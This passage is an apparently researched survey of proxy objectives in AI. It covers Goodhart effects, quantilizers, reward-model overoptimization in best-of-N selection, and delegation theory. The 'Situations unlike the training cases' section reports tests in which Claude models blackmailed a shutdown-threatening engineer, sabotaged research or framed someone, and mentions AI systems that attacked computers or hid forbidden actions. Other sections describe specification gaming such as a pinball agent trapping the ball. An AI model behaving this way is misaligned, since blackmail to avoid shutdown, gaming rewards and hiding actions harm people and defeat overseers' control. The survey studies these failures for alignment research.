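Neth objects that the result depends heavily on the proviso about how far an attribute can fall. He imagines someone who values happiness, x, and beauty, y, and whose true value is x + y. The feasible states satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither attribute can fall below 0. Both attributes start at 2, for a total of 4. An agent that counts only happiness raises it to 4.25 and lets beauty fall to 0. The total is then 4.25, slightly higher than at the start, even though the compactness condition holds.

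The result changes if beauty can fall further.

| Lowest possible beauty | Final happiness | Final total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

If beauty can fall below about −0.26, the agent leaves the person worse off than at the start. Lowering beauty from −1 to −10 raises happiness by only 0.04, but an agent that ignores beauty does so anyway.

Neth also finds the compactness condition too strict, because it excludes every value function with a lower limit. If no state can be worth less than 0, the set of states worth at least 0 includes every state, even those with a beauty of minus a billion, so it extends forever. Yet the agent can still do harm with such a value function. Neth squeezes x + y into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped curve, which doesn't change how the person ranks the states, and the agent still ends up in the same corner,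 with all happiness and no beauty.

He proposes two other conditions. One of them, Minimal Balance, holds if, in every best feasible state, at least one attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum. The agent drives all the missing attributes to their minimum, so it can't reach a best state when Minimal Balance holds. In the example, the best state has 3.32 of each attribute and a total of 6.64, so Minimal Balance holds and the agent falls short by 2.40. If learning and using her true value function would lose the person less than 2.40 in value, she should do that instead of relying on the proxy.

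Actual Balance is a stronger condition. It holds if some missing attribute is now above its minimum and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. The agent then leaves things worse than they are today. If the attributes start at 2 and 2, the condition fails, because the agent's final total of 4.25 is higher than the starting total of 4. If they start at 3 and 3, it holds, and the agent lowers the total from 6 to 4.25.

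Neth defends Actual Balance on the grounds that the present world is already fairly well-rounded. But the condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, so the argument depends on whether the condition holds for a particular attribute. It is plausible for breathable air and much less so for the charm of hand-painted shop signs. The agent must also be able to gain something by reducing the attribute. Neth accepts that an agent with little control over the world may never reduce it far enough to cause harm, and that his long-run results don't show how soon the harm begins.

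The same reasoning applies to proxies that only correlate with what a person wants. If she cares only about x and the agent pursues only y, the proxy omits x, and the agent drives x to its minimum if x and y compete for resources. This can happen even if x and y were correlated in every state anyone had seen before the agent began acting.

### Holding the rest fixed, or changing the proxy

One remedy is to forbid the agent from affecting anything its proxy leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the missing attributes stay at their starting levels, and the proxy correctly measures the value of the others given those levels, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true value. In Neth's example, an agent that has to keep beauty at 2 can raise happiness to 4, for a total of 6. This is much better than 4.25 and close to the best possible total of 6.64.

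Holding a long list of attributes fixed is difficult when nobody has written them down. Researchers on impact avoidance try to do this by limiting changes to the world as a whole. In 2017, for example, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed a large penalty for any difference between the world as it is and the world as it would have been without the AI. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably. A general penalty also discourages improvements, so an attribute that starts at a bad level stays there.

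Another remedy is to keep changing the proxy. To choose what goes into it, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of attribute i as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

where U is true value. This is the value gained per unit of resources spent on the attribute. On the website, sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ), so at the start it is 0.17 for revenue and engagement and 0.08 for diversity and well-being. That is why the proxy helped at first. At a level of 5 all four sensitivities are equal, and any further exchange does harm.

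Suppose the proxy contains the J most sensitive attributes and trades them off correctly, and the agent is efficient, meaning it never gives up one thing without gaining another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small moves that raise the proxy then raise true value too. If the person updates the proxy before the moves add up to a large one, she can keep improving the world until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. Without efficiency, there is no such guarantee. The agent might destroy any amount of diversity for a trivial gain in revenue, and in the worst case the person does best to switch it off at once.

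In theory, the remedies work best together. The proxy contains only the most and the least sensitive attributes, the agent holds everything else fixed, and the person keeps updating the proxy as sensitivities change. If true value and the resource constraint have suitable curvature, the world converges on the best feasible state. At each stage the person needs to know only a few tradeoffs near the present state rather than a full value function.

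Neth replies that this still requires too much. To find the sensitivities, she has to measure every attribute and its effect on true value, and people use proxies because they can't do that. He considers a less demanding approach, "chill optimization," in which she stops the agent whenever things seem to be getting worse and then looks for a better proxy. She only needs to know whether things are getting better or worse. But she may miss delayed harm or blame the agent for harm it didn't cause. The agent also has to let her stop it.

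His objection is strongest for attributes that nobody can measure and weaker for those that people didn't think to list but recognize when they go wrong. A client who forgot to mention dryness will notice damp when she views the flat and can update her list before the assistant signs anything.

### One misjudged state

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask how strict a pre-release test of an agent would have to be to catch bad proxies. They call a proxy catastrophic if sufficiently strong optimization always reduces true value to the lowest value of any state. Their simplest model has a finite number of states with values from 0 to 1, and the test limits the share of states to which the agent assigns the wrong value.

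In their example, an agent controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. Turning one train slows traffic, but turning both causes a crash.

| Setting of the switches | True value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn | 0 | 1 |

The agent is right about three of the four states but prefers the crash. Cross and colleagues model stronger optimization as a probability distribution that concentrates on the states the agent values most. One version multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(kg), where g is the agent's value for the state and k is its optimizing power, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. If all four states start equally likely, a weak optimizer with this proxy does little damage, since expected true value is 0.50 at k = 0 and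 0.49 at k = 1. It falls to 0.26 at k = 10 and 0.01 at k = 50.

When people regard no state as perfect, there is always a catastrophic proxy with only one wrong value. A system of twenty on/off switches has more than a million states, so even a test that allowed only one error per million states could pass a catastrophic proxy. If people regard some states as perfect, with a value of 1, a catastrophic proxy needs more errors, because the agent might otherwise settle on one of those states. When true value takes at least three different levels, the proxy has to misjudge every perfect state and one other state. With 100 perfect states out of 1,000, that means 101 errors.

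If states vary continuously, no test of this kind is strict enough to rule out a catastrophic proxy. Cross and colleagues suppose that developers can ensure, for any α and β above zero, that the agent's values are off by more than α with a probability below β. A proxy can still pass if it matches true value almost everywhere but has a thin spike at the worst state. A random sample will probably miss the spike, but an optimizer will eventually find it.

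A limit on the error in every state is far more useful than a limit on how often errors occur. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proves that if the proxy is within ε of true value for every policy the agent could choose, maximizing the proxy loses at most 2ε, because the agent may overrate its choice by up to ε and underrate the best policy by up to ε. In *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the work by Cross and colleagues, the researchers agree that such a limit would exclude the worst proxies, but they doubt that anyone could guarantee it, since an error in one small region is enough to violate it.

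These theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues emphasize this and call the spiked proxy in their proof "not particularly natural." Estimating the likelihood would require assigning a probability to each proxy. One could assume that training favors simple functions, but which functions count as simple depends on the programming language used to describe them. By choosing the language, one can make catastrophe as likely or unlikely as one wants.

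*But exactly how complex and fragile* gives a reason to expect milder errors from machine learning than from an explicit list of human values. Someone writing such a list might forget consciousness, just as someone describing a face might forget to mention nostrils. A modern system that learns from examples may learn the concept of a face imperfectly, but the faces it generates usually look like faces. The values it learns might likewise be slightly off without missing anything essential.

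Strong optimization makes a proxy's rare errors matter. Suppose a proxy wrongly gives its highest rating to one terrible plan in a million. An agent that picks the highest-rated of ten random plans has a 1 in 100,000 chance of choosing such a plan, while one that picks the highest-rated of a million has a 63 percent chance.

### Every attribute, traded off at the wrong rates

An agent can also know every attribute that matters and still get the tradeoffs wrong. Cross and colleagues call an agent's value function a tradeoff proxy if it is continuous and rises with each attribute people care about. An agent with such a value function always chooses an option on the Pareto frontier, the set of all Pareto-optimal options.

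Cross and colleagues prove that when the attributes' levels have limits, every point on the Pareto frontier, including the worst, can be reached by optimizing some tradeoff proxy. Roughly, this is because a proxy can score every option by the attribute on which it falls furthest short of a chosen Pareto-optimal point. Every other option falls short on at least one attribute, so the chosen point scores highest. A restaurant's agent that cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might therefore serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction entirely.

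The worst point on the frontier is usually better than the worst feasible state. A tradeoff proxy can reduce true value to that of the worst feasible state only if the frontier has a point where no other option is worse on every attribute. The corners of some diamond-shaped regions are like this, but Cross and colleagues consider such shapes unnatural. How bad the frontier gets depends on both what the agent can do and how wrong its values are.

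Suppose true value is 2a + b, and the agent maximizes a + 2b. The loss depends on which options are available.

| Frontier | Best option (a, b) | Agent's choice (a, b) | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b = 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 50% |
| a² + b² = 1 | 0.89, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.89 | 20% |
| a⁴ + b⁴ = 1 | 0.92, 0.73 | 0.73, 0.92 | 7% |

On the circle, the best true value is √5, or 2.24, and the agent's choice has a true value of 4/√5, or 1.79. On the straight line, the best is 2 and the agent gets 1. When the frontier curves outward, each further gain in b requires giving up more of a, so the agent stops before it has given up all of a. On a straight frontier, the exchange rate stays the same, so the agent goes all the way to the corner.

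As McClelland found, the loss is much smaller when the weights are in the right order. An agent that maximizes 3a + b loses 1 percent on the circle and nothing on the straight line. But the right order prevents a loss on this line only because a and b exchange one for one. If giving up one unit of a yielded 2.5 units of b, the best choice would be all b, but an agent that maximizes 3a + b would still choose all a and lose 20 percent.

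Flat frontiers are normal for agents that plan. In a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, the discounted state-action visit counts of all policies form a polytope, whose faces are flat. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this to explain when pursuing a proxy starts to lower the true reward. When the agent reaches the boundary of the polytope, it has to turn and follow a face. True reward can start to fall only if the angle between the true and proxy rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to the face.

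The straight line a + b = 1 meets this condition, with angles of 37 and 18 degrees. Suppose the agent starts with nothing and always moves in the direction that raises a + 2b fastest. It reaches the line at a = 1/3, b = 2/3, where true value is 1.33. It then slides along the line until b is 1, and true value falls to 1. On the circle, the agent has already maximized its proxy when it reaches the frontier, so true value never falls. A polytope with many small faces is nearly round, so moving from one corner to the next changes little.

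### Why rough weights can survive a long search

In the earlier simulations, choosing with rough weights usually gave the best option. The theorems don't contradict this, because they allow the proxy to be almost any increasing function. When true value and the proxy are both weighted sums of the same scores, and the scores stay between 0 and 1, the proxy can't rise sharply in some unexpected region.

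For the client whose true weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the sum reciprocal weights for her order are 0.522, 0.304 and 0.174. The first two are too high by a total of 0.026, and the third is too low by the same amount. The assistant therefore can't misjudge any flat by more than 0.026, and by the 2ε rule it can't lose more than 0.052, however many flats it searches.

A similar limit applies to a missing attribute. Suppose dryness is scored from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 0.05. If the assistant ignores it but weighs everything else correctly, the client loses at most 0.05, because that is all dryness can add to a flat's total. If a very damp flat could score −10, she could lose 0.55, and a weight based on ordinary flats doesn't show how low an unusually damp one could score. Neth's floor under beauty limits the loss in the same way as keeping dryness between 0 and 1.

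Yudkowsky's examples don't fit a weighted sum with small weights. If a future without conscious beings is worth nothing however many discoveries it contains, consciousness multiplies the rest of value instead of adding to it, just as quality of life multiplies years of life. Leaving out a factor that might be zero can therefore lose all the value. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, but that sum has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a factor falls without limit as the factor approaches zero.

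Whether value is fragile thus depends partly on whether it contains such factors and partly on whether an agent can push them toward zero. An assistant that chooses among flats can't remove consciousness from the world, but an agent that reshapes whole societies might, and that would be a greater worry than small errors in its weights.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that limits how hard it optimizes. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how it works. The agent starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by its proxy and picks at random from the top share q, in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 1, it copies the person. As q shrinks toward zero, it becomes a maximizer among the actions a person might take.

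A quantilizer can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of copying the person. Suppose a human signaller has a 60 percent chance of sending both trains straight, a 25 percent chance of turning only train 2, a 14.9 percent chance of turning only train 1, and a 0.1 percent chance of turning both. A quantilizer with the faulty values from the railway example then gets these results.

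| Share q | Chance of a crash | Expected proxy value | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.776 | 0.775 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.900 | 0.898 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.901 | 0.891 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.910 | 0.810 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 1.000 | 0 |

Mild selection removes most of the signaller's unnecessary turns and adds little risk. Stronger selection keeps raising the proxy value while true value falls, so someone who sees only the proxy value has no reason to stop at q = 0.5. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that adjusting q in this way seems to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly with no earlier sign of trouble.

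*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that if the proxy never underrates an action, and overrates the person's own actions by at most k on average, a quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected proxy value minus k/q. In the railway example k is 0.001, so with q = 0.1 the guarantee is 0.901 − 0.01 = 0.891, which is exactly what the agent gets. No other strategy has a better guarantee in such cases. If the proxy may instead underrate actions by any amount but overrate them only by a limited amount, either copying the person or maximizing the proxy outright has the better guarantee.

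Carey also tested quantilizers in three games, using recordings of people playing. In one, the proxy rewarded a car for being far to the right, and a maximizer parked on a hill instead of driving to the finish. In another, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the robot fell over. In the third, the proxy was the score in a pinball game, and a maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points forever. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizers in all three games. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, and in the other two the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

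These results are a modest success, since copying people was already a strong alternative. The guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, but Carey's agents learned to approximate one from a few hundred or a few thousand recordings. Only pinball met the condition for the guarantee, yet quantilization worked best in the hopping game.

The base distribution can protect attributes that nobody listed. If 1 percent of the flats that people rent are damp, an assistant that picks at random from the top tenth will choose a damp one at most 10 percent of the time, even if dryness isn't on its list. This protection depends on the quality of the distribution, and it weakens when the agent makes many choices. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses afresh at each of three steps can make a particular sequence of actions up to a thousand times as likely as it is under the base distribution. MIRI reports that Taylor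 found quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions often have very high or very low value.

A quantilizer that can build other agents might hand its task to a maximizer. MIRI suggests that it would avoid this if the base distribution made such a handoff unusual, but *Embedded Agency* argues that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its restraint when it improves itself or builds a successor.

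Optimizing less strongly also reduces performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that the added safety is unlikely to justify this loss, because weaker optimization limits an agent's planning everywhere, including where the proxy is sound. The loss matters most for tasks where people hope AI will far outperform them. If only one in a billion of the plans a person might propose would cure a disease, a 0.01-quantilizer has at most a one in ten million chance of choosing such a plan on each try.

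## What language models show about partial specifications

Quantilizers limit how hard they optimize a proxy because nobody knows where it goes wrong. With language models, researchers can measure where that happens. They learn a proxy from people's choices between answers, use it to pick answers from longer and longer lists, and check how good the picks are.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

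A language model writes an answer to a prompt, such as a question or an instruction. To find out which answers people like, developers show them two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They then train a second model, the reward model, to rate answers in a way that fits these choices. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, describe the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model. If r(a) and r(b) are the ratings of two answers, a person prefers a with probability

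P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

A lead of 1 means people prefer *a* 73 percent of the time, and a lead of 3 means they prefer it 95 percent of the time. Training adjusts the ratings to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

People's comparisons between answers are a partial specification, because many reward functions fit them. Some differences between these functions are harmless, such as one rating every answer to a prompt 10 points higher than another does. But if the preferred answer in every pair was both more accurate and more neatly formatted, the comparisons don't show whether people cared about accuracy or formatting, and the training method determines which one the model rewards. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, note that reward models often favor formatting and other surface patterns that don't make an answer better.

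The corner test shows when a specification doesn't determine which of two options is better. An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score, so one answer nearly always scores higher, and an agent that looks only at the scores can't tell whether the difference is well supported or a guess.

### Picking the best of N answers

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N answers to a prompt and the system returns the one the reward model rates highest. Raising N from 10 to 1,000 makes the option set a hundred times larger while the specification stays the same. Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as it would be in a single sample, the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 1/N.

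Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the classic experiment on what happens as N grows. Asking people to judge every selected answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on 90 percent of the labels, used those smaller models to select answers, and scored the selections with the gold model.

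The gold rating first rose with N and then fell, while the smaller model's own rating kept rising. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues measured how far selection moves the answers away from what the language model would normally write. For best-of-N, their measure is

d = √(log N − (N − 1)/N)

and the gain in gold rating is close to

R = d(α − βd)

α describes how fast the rating improves at first, and β describes how fast errors offset that improvement. The researchers chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for N up to 60,000.

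The peak comes at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the best N is about 1,400. At 60,000 answers, the agent has lost 7 percent of its peak gain, and losing all of it would take about 200 billion answers. Sampling overoptimizes slowly because d grows with the square root of the logarithm of N. Reinforcement learning, which retrains the language model itself to earn high ratings, can move much further from the original answers.

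Rough weights would not produce this decline. If the proxy were the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting harder on the proxy would always raise the true value, though by less than it raised the proxy score. Gao and colleagues point this out and conclude that their reward models must also have made errors of another kind. A few badly overrated answers, like the thin spike in Cross and colleagues' proof, would explain the decline.

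### What more comparisons buy

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, training the reward models on more comparisons made the gold rating higher and the decline smaller. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Four times as many comparisons helped a great deal, but going over the same comparisons four times didn't help at all, so the reward models were limited by the amount of information about preferences in their training data.

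Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the true values of different answers are independent and normally distributed. A comparison then gives no information about any answer outside the pair. Since M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, the most an agent can gain is roughly what it would get by picking the best of those. If D is the amount by which selection may change the distribution of answers (d² in the formula above), the expected gain is at most

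σ√(2 · min{D, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true values and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a new prompt. With p = 0.01 and no limit on D, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.3 standard deviations, and a million allow 4.5. A hundred times the data therefore raises the limit by about a third. Selecting harder than the data support adds nothing in this model, so N should grow at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

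Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each trained reward model, they found the N up to 8,192 that gave the highest gold rating. With the smallest reward model and noise-free labels, the square root of log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best N, log M explained 99.0 percent, and a straight line in M explained 57 percent. This test therefore rules out steady gains from more data but barely distinguishes the two logarithmic formulas. The square root's advantage was clearer with larger reward models.

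The test prompts were all new. A reward model that had learned only about the answers in its training pairs would not have improved on them, so the models must have learned something more general. The theory represents this ability to generalize with the fraction p but does not explain where the ability comes from.

### When a longer list helps and when it hurts

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, separate two effects of raising N. A longer list is more likely to contain a good answer, but also more likely to contain one that the reward model badly overrates. If values lie between 0 and 1, and we leave out constant and logarithmic factors, their limit on expected regret is

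C/N + ε√N

C measures coverage, or how readily the language model produces good answers. If the aim is to match someone who picks at random from the best tenth of the model's answers, C is 10. ε is the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on the answers the language model normally produces. The table uses C = 10 and ε = 0.001.

| N | Loss from missing good answers | Loss from overrated answers | Total |
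|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.110 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.032 | 0.042 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.101 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.316 | 0.316 |

A reward model that overrates one answer in a million by a full point and scores the rest perfectly has a root-mean-square error ε of only 0.001. Huang and colleagues prove that regret grows like ε√N in some cases, so the loss from overrated answers isn't just a cautious estimate.

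A developer who knew C and ε could choose N well, but both vary from prompt to prompt. Even the ideal N doesn't always make the best use of the reward model. If ε falls by a factor of 1,000, the general guarantee for best-of-N improves by a factor of about 100, while the guarantee for the best possible method improves by a factor of 1,000. Best-of-N matches the best method, up to a logarithmic factor, when no good answer is much rarer in the language model's output than in the ideal choice.

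### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

The method that Huang and colleagues propose lets the developer set the strength of selection independently of the length of the list. It gives each answer a weight of (r − λ)/β, where r is the answer's rating, or zero if that is negative, and picks at random in proportion to the weights. The developer chooses β, and the method sets λ so that the weights average 1. Suppose nine of ten answers have a rating of 0.5 and one has 0.9. The method picks the top answer 46 percent of the time with β = 0.1 and 17 percent of the time with β = 0.5. Because the weights have an upper limit, one absurdly overrated answer can't dominate the selection from a very long list, and the guarantee on regret doesn't get worse as the list grows.

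In tests on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, regularization mainly protected against a bad reward model. With the weakest of four reward models, picking the best of 8,192 answers (best-of-N) made a small language model 5.6 percent less accurate than answering once, while the regularized method made it 0.9 percent more accurate. With the two strongest, both methods improved accuracy by 12 to 13 percent, and best-of-N was slightly ahead. Across all the tests, many of the differences were not statistically significant, even though the researchers had picked the best β for their method.

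Yu and colleagues consider this approach too conservative because it discourages all unusual answers, even when the reward model is unlikely to be wrong about them. They instead lower each answer's rating according to how unfamiliar the answer is. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers to GSM8K problems. The network predicts poorly on answers unlike those, so they use the size of its error as the penalty. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

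| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder math) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two tests, the system did best when it ignored the reward model and picked the answer most typical of the language model. The penalty also has a drawback that these tests barely measure. It counts against an excellent unusual answer as much as a bad one, just as the robot avoids a pot of gold along with the lava.

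Another option is to tune how hard the system selects. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which selecting too hard must eventually lower true value, and offers a method called HedgeTune for finding the best stopping point. None of these methods improves the specification. For instance, *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that if a faulty safety filter lets a bad answer onto the list of candidates, regularization can limit how often the system picks that answer but can't remove it from the list.

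### Choosing well without learning the reward

Most of this theory starts from a reward model with a given error, but Hanneke and colleagues ask when a system can learn to choose well from data alone. In their setting, every answer is either good or bad, and the language model gives a good one with probability at least γ on almost every prompt. The system sees m training prompts with k answers each, and labels showing which answers are good. It then gets a new prompt with k answers and must pick a good one.

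The list must be long enough to contain a good answer. If γ is 0.1, a list of 37 answers has less than a 2.5 percent chance of containing no good ones. The learner also needs some prior limit on what the true reward function could be, and the main theorem gives the exact condition this limit must meet. Take d prompts, each with a pair of answers, and suppose that for every way of choosing one answer from each pair, some possible reward function makes the chosen answers good and the others bad. The "alignment dimension" is the largest d for which such prompts and pairs exist. The learner can succeed if and only if this dimension is finite. The number of training prompts it needs grows roughly as k²d/ε, where ε is the share of new prompts on which it may fail.

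The learning method trains a comparator only on mixed pairs, in which one answer is good and the other bad, and never rates individual answers. For a new prompt, it compares every pair of answers on the list and returns the answer with the most wins. If the comparator is right about every mixed pair, the method returns a good answer whenever the list contains one. Suppose the list has B bad answers. Each good answer beats all of them, so it has at least B wins, however the comparator ranks the good answers against each other. A bad answer can beat only the other B − 1 bad ones.

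One example shows how little a learner may need to know. A language model produces a long list of answers to a prompt, and the learner picks one. Every prompt has only two possible answers, so the list contains repeats. The first answer is always good, and the second is good on some prompts and bad on others, with no pattern. No amount of training reveals whether the second answer is good on a new prompt, so the reward function is impossible to learn. The learner can still choose well without any data by picking the first answer whenever it is on the list. If only the second appears, it is almost certainly good, because the model rarely produces a long list without a good answer. A learner that first fits a reward function to the data can fail, because a function that wrongly rates the second answer as good on every new prompt may fit the data perfectly.

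Pessimism can fail too. In another example, each prompt has two answers, and the first is good on every prompt except possibly one unknown prompt, where the second is good instead. A pessimistic learner accepts an answer only if it is good under every reward function that fits the data. On a new prompt, the learner can't rule out that this is the exception, so it rejects both answers, even though always picking the first would be wrong on at most one prompt.

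These results make the strongest case for partial specifications, but they rely on favorable assumptions. The labels are all correct, the true reward function is among those the learner considers, and new prompts come from the same source as the training prompts. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for kinds of prompts that were absent from training. Hanneke and colleagues also leave open whether a learned reward with more than two levels could do as well as their comparator.

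### Situations unlike the training cases

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested how training carries over to new situations in their AI model, Claude. An earlier study had placed AI models in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI that is about to be shut down finds evidence of an engineer's affair and can use it for blackmail. Claude misbehaved in these tests, and the researchers now think this was because its safety training didn't cover such cases. It had learned good behavior mainly from ordinary conversations, in which it had no tools to act with.

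Researchers retrained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of dilemma: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training examples | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Good behavior in dilemmas like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | about 3% |
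| A larger set of these | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

The first set showed Claude doing the right thing in thousands of cases much like the test, but it changed little. The answers with more reasoning came from the same kinds of dilemma and ended in the same choice. One explanation is that a bare refusal to blackmail someone fits many values, such as respecting privacy, accepting shutdown or avoiding getting caught, and a stated reason rules some of these out. The quality of the reasons also mattered. Misbehavior rose from about 1 percent to 19 percent when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to match its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

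The advice examples look least like the test, since the user faces the dilemma and Claude takes no action. Training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much test-like data, and the resulting model did best on a separate automated audit covering many other kinds of misbehavior. Training on test-like cases improved scores on the test but not on such audits, so it made the test less useful as a warning without making the model much safer in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on test-like cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations very unlike its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them.

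General principles also helped without any examples of dilemmas like the test. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. That is a large improvement, but a model that still blackmails someone in about a fifth of cases has not learned enough to act well in that situation.

These experiments are good evidence that training on some datasets generalizes much further than training on others with the same amount of text, but they can't establish that any dataset is sufficient. Many different sets of values are consistent with a rate near zero in three kinds of dilemma, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behavior in situations their tests don't cover. They also don't fully understand why their methods work.

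Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly." Lindsey's team at Anthropic studies how AI models work internally and investigates cases of misbehavior. The post mentions incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take. Because the team looks into failures, we can't infer from this judgment how often training generalizes well. The judgment is compatible with the earlier results, since the best of several training sets can generalize well even if most don't. But it is a reason not to assume that a method that worked for blackmail will work for other problems.

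Training does seem to carry over to new situations when researchers can define and measure a failure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These tests covered new situations but only failures that the researchers had already named, much as an assistant with dryness on its list can check a flat it has never seen. Researchers can't develop methods this way for a failure that nobody has named, because they have no benchmark for it.

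## Delegating one decision, a class of decisions, or all of them

People often delegate decisions to agents whose values differ from theirs. An investor may use an adviser who charges fees she would rather not pay, because he knows more about investing than she does. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask what someone has to believe about an agent for delegation to make sense when she is unsure what the agent believes and wants.

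### What a person must believe

In their model, a person assigns probabilities to a finite number of states of the world. The agent has its own probabilities and utility function, and picks the act with the highest expected utility under them. The person "values" the agent if, in every decision the model allows, she expects its choice to be at least as good for her as any act she could pick herself.

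If a person and her agent are sure to want the same things, only their beliefs matter for delegation. Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that she values such an agent exactly when she totally trusts it. Total trust means that whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, she expects it to be at least t too.

Herrmann and colleagues extend the result to agents whose values may differ from hers. Let u be her utility function and V the agent's, and let [ω] stand for the fact that the agent has the beliefs and values it has in state ω. She values the agent if and only if, for every state and any two acts a and b,

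if E(u(a) | [ω]) > E(u(b) | [ω]), then E_ω(V(a)) > E_ω(V(b))

The first comparison uses her probabilities and the second uses the agent's. If she would prefer a to b once she knew exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent must also prefer a to b.

The proof starts from a single case in which the agent would pick b and she would prefer a. It then constructs two acts that differ only in that case, where one gives a and the other gives b. If she delegates the choice between them, she can only lose. The proof requires a set of acts rich enough that any two can be combined, so that one applies if some event happens and the other applies if it doesn't.

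When a person delegates fewer decisions, the agent can differ more from her and still be worth delegating to. Herrmann and colleagues imagine someone who thinks the chance of rain is 50 percent. Her agent will put it at either 60 or 40 percent, and she believes the agent is underconfident, so that rain is certain if it says 60 and impossible if it says 40. She will be offered a bet that pays 1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't know yet. She should let the agent decide whether to buy, whatever the price turns out to be. At 0.5, the agent buys only when it is going to rain, which gains her 0.25 on average. At 0.9, the agent refuses even when rain is certain, but she would have refused too without its forecast, so she loses nothing by delegating.

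The agent loses this status if the class includes one more bet, also priced at 0.9, that is void whenever the forecast is 40 percent. She would buy this bet and gain 0.05 on average, but the agent would refuse it.

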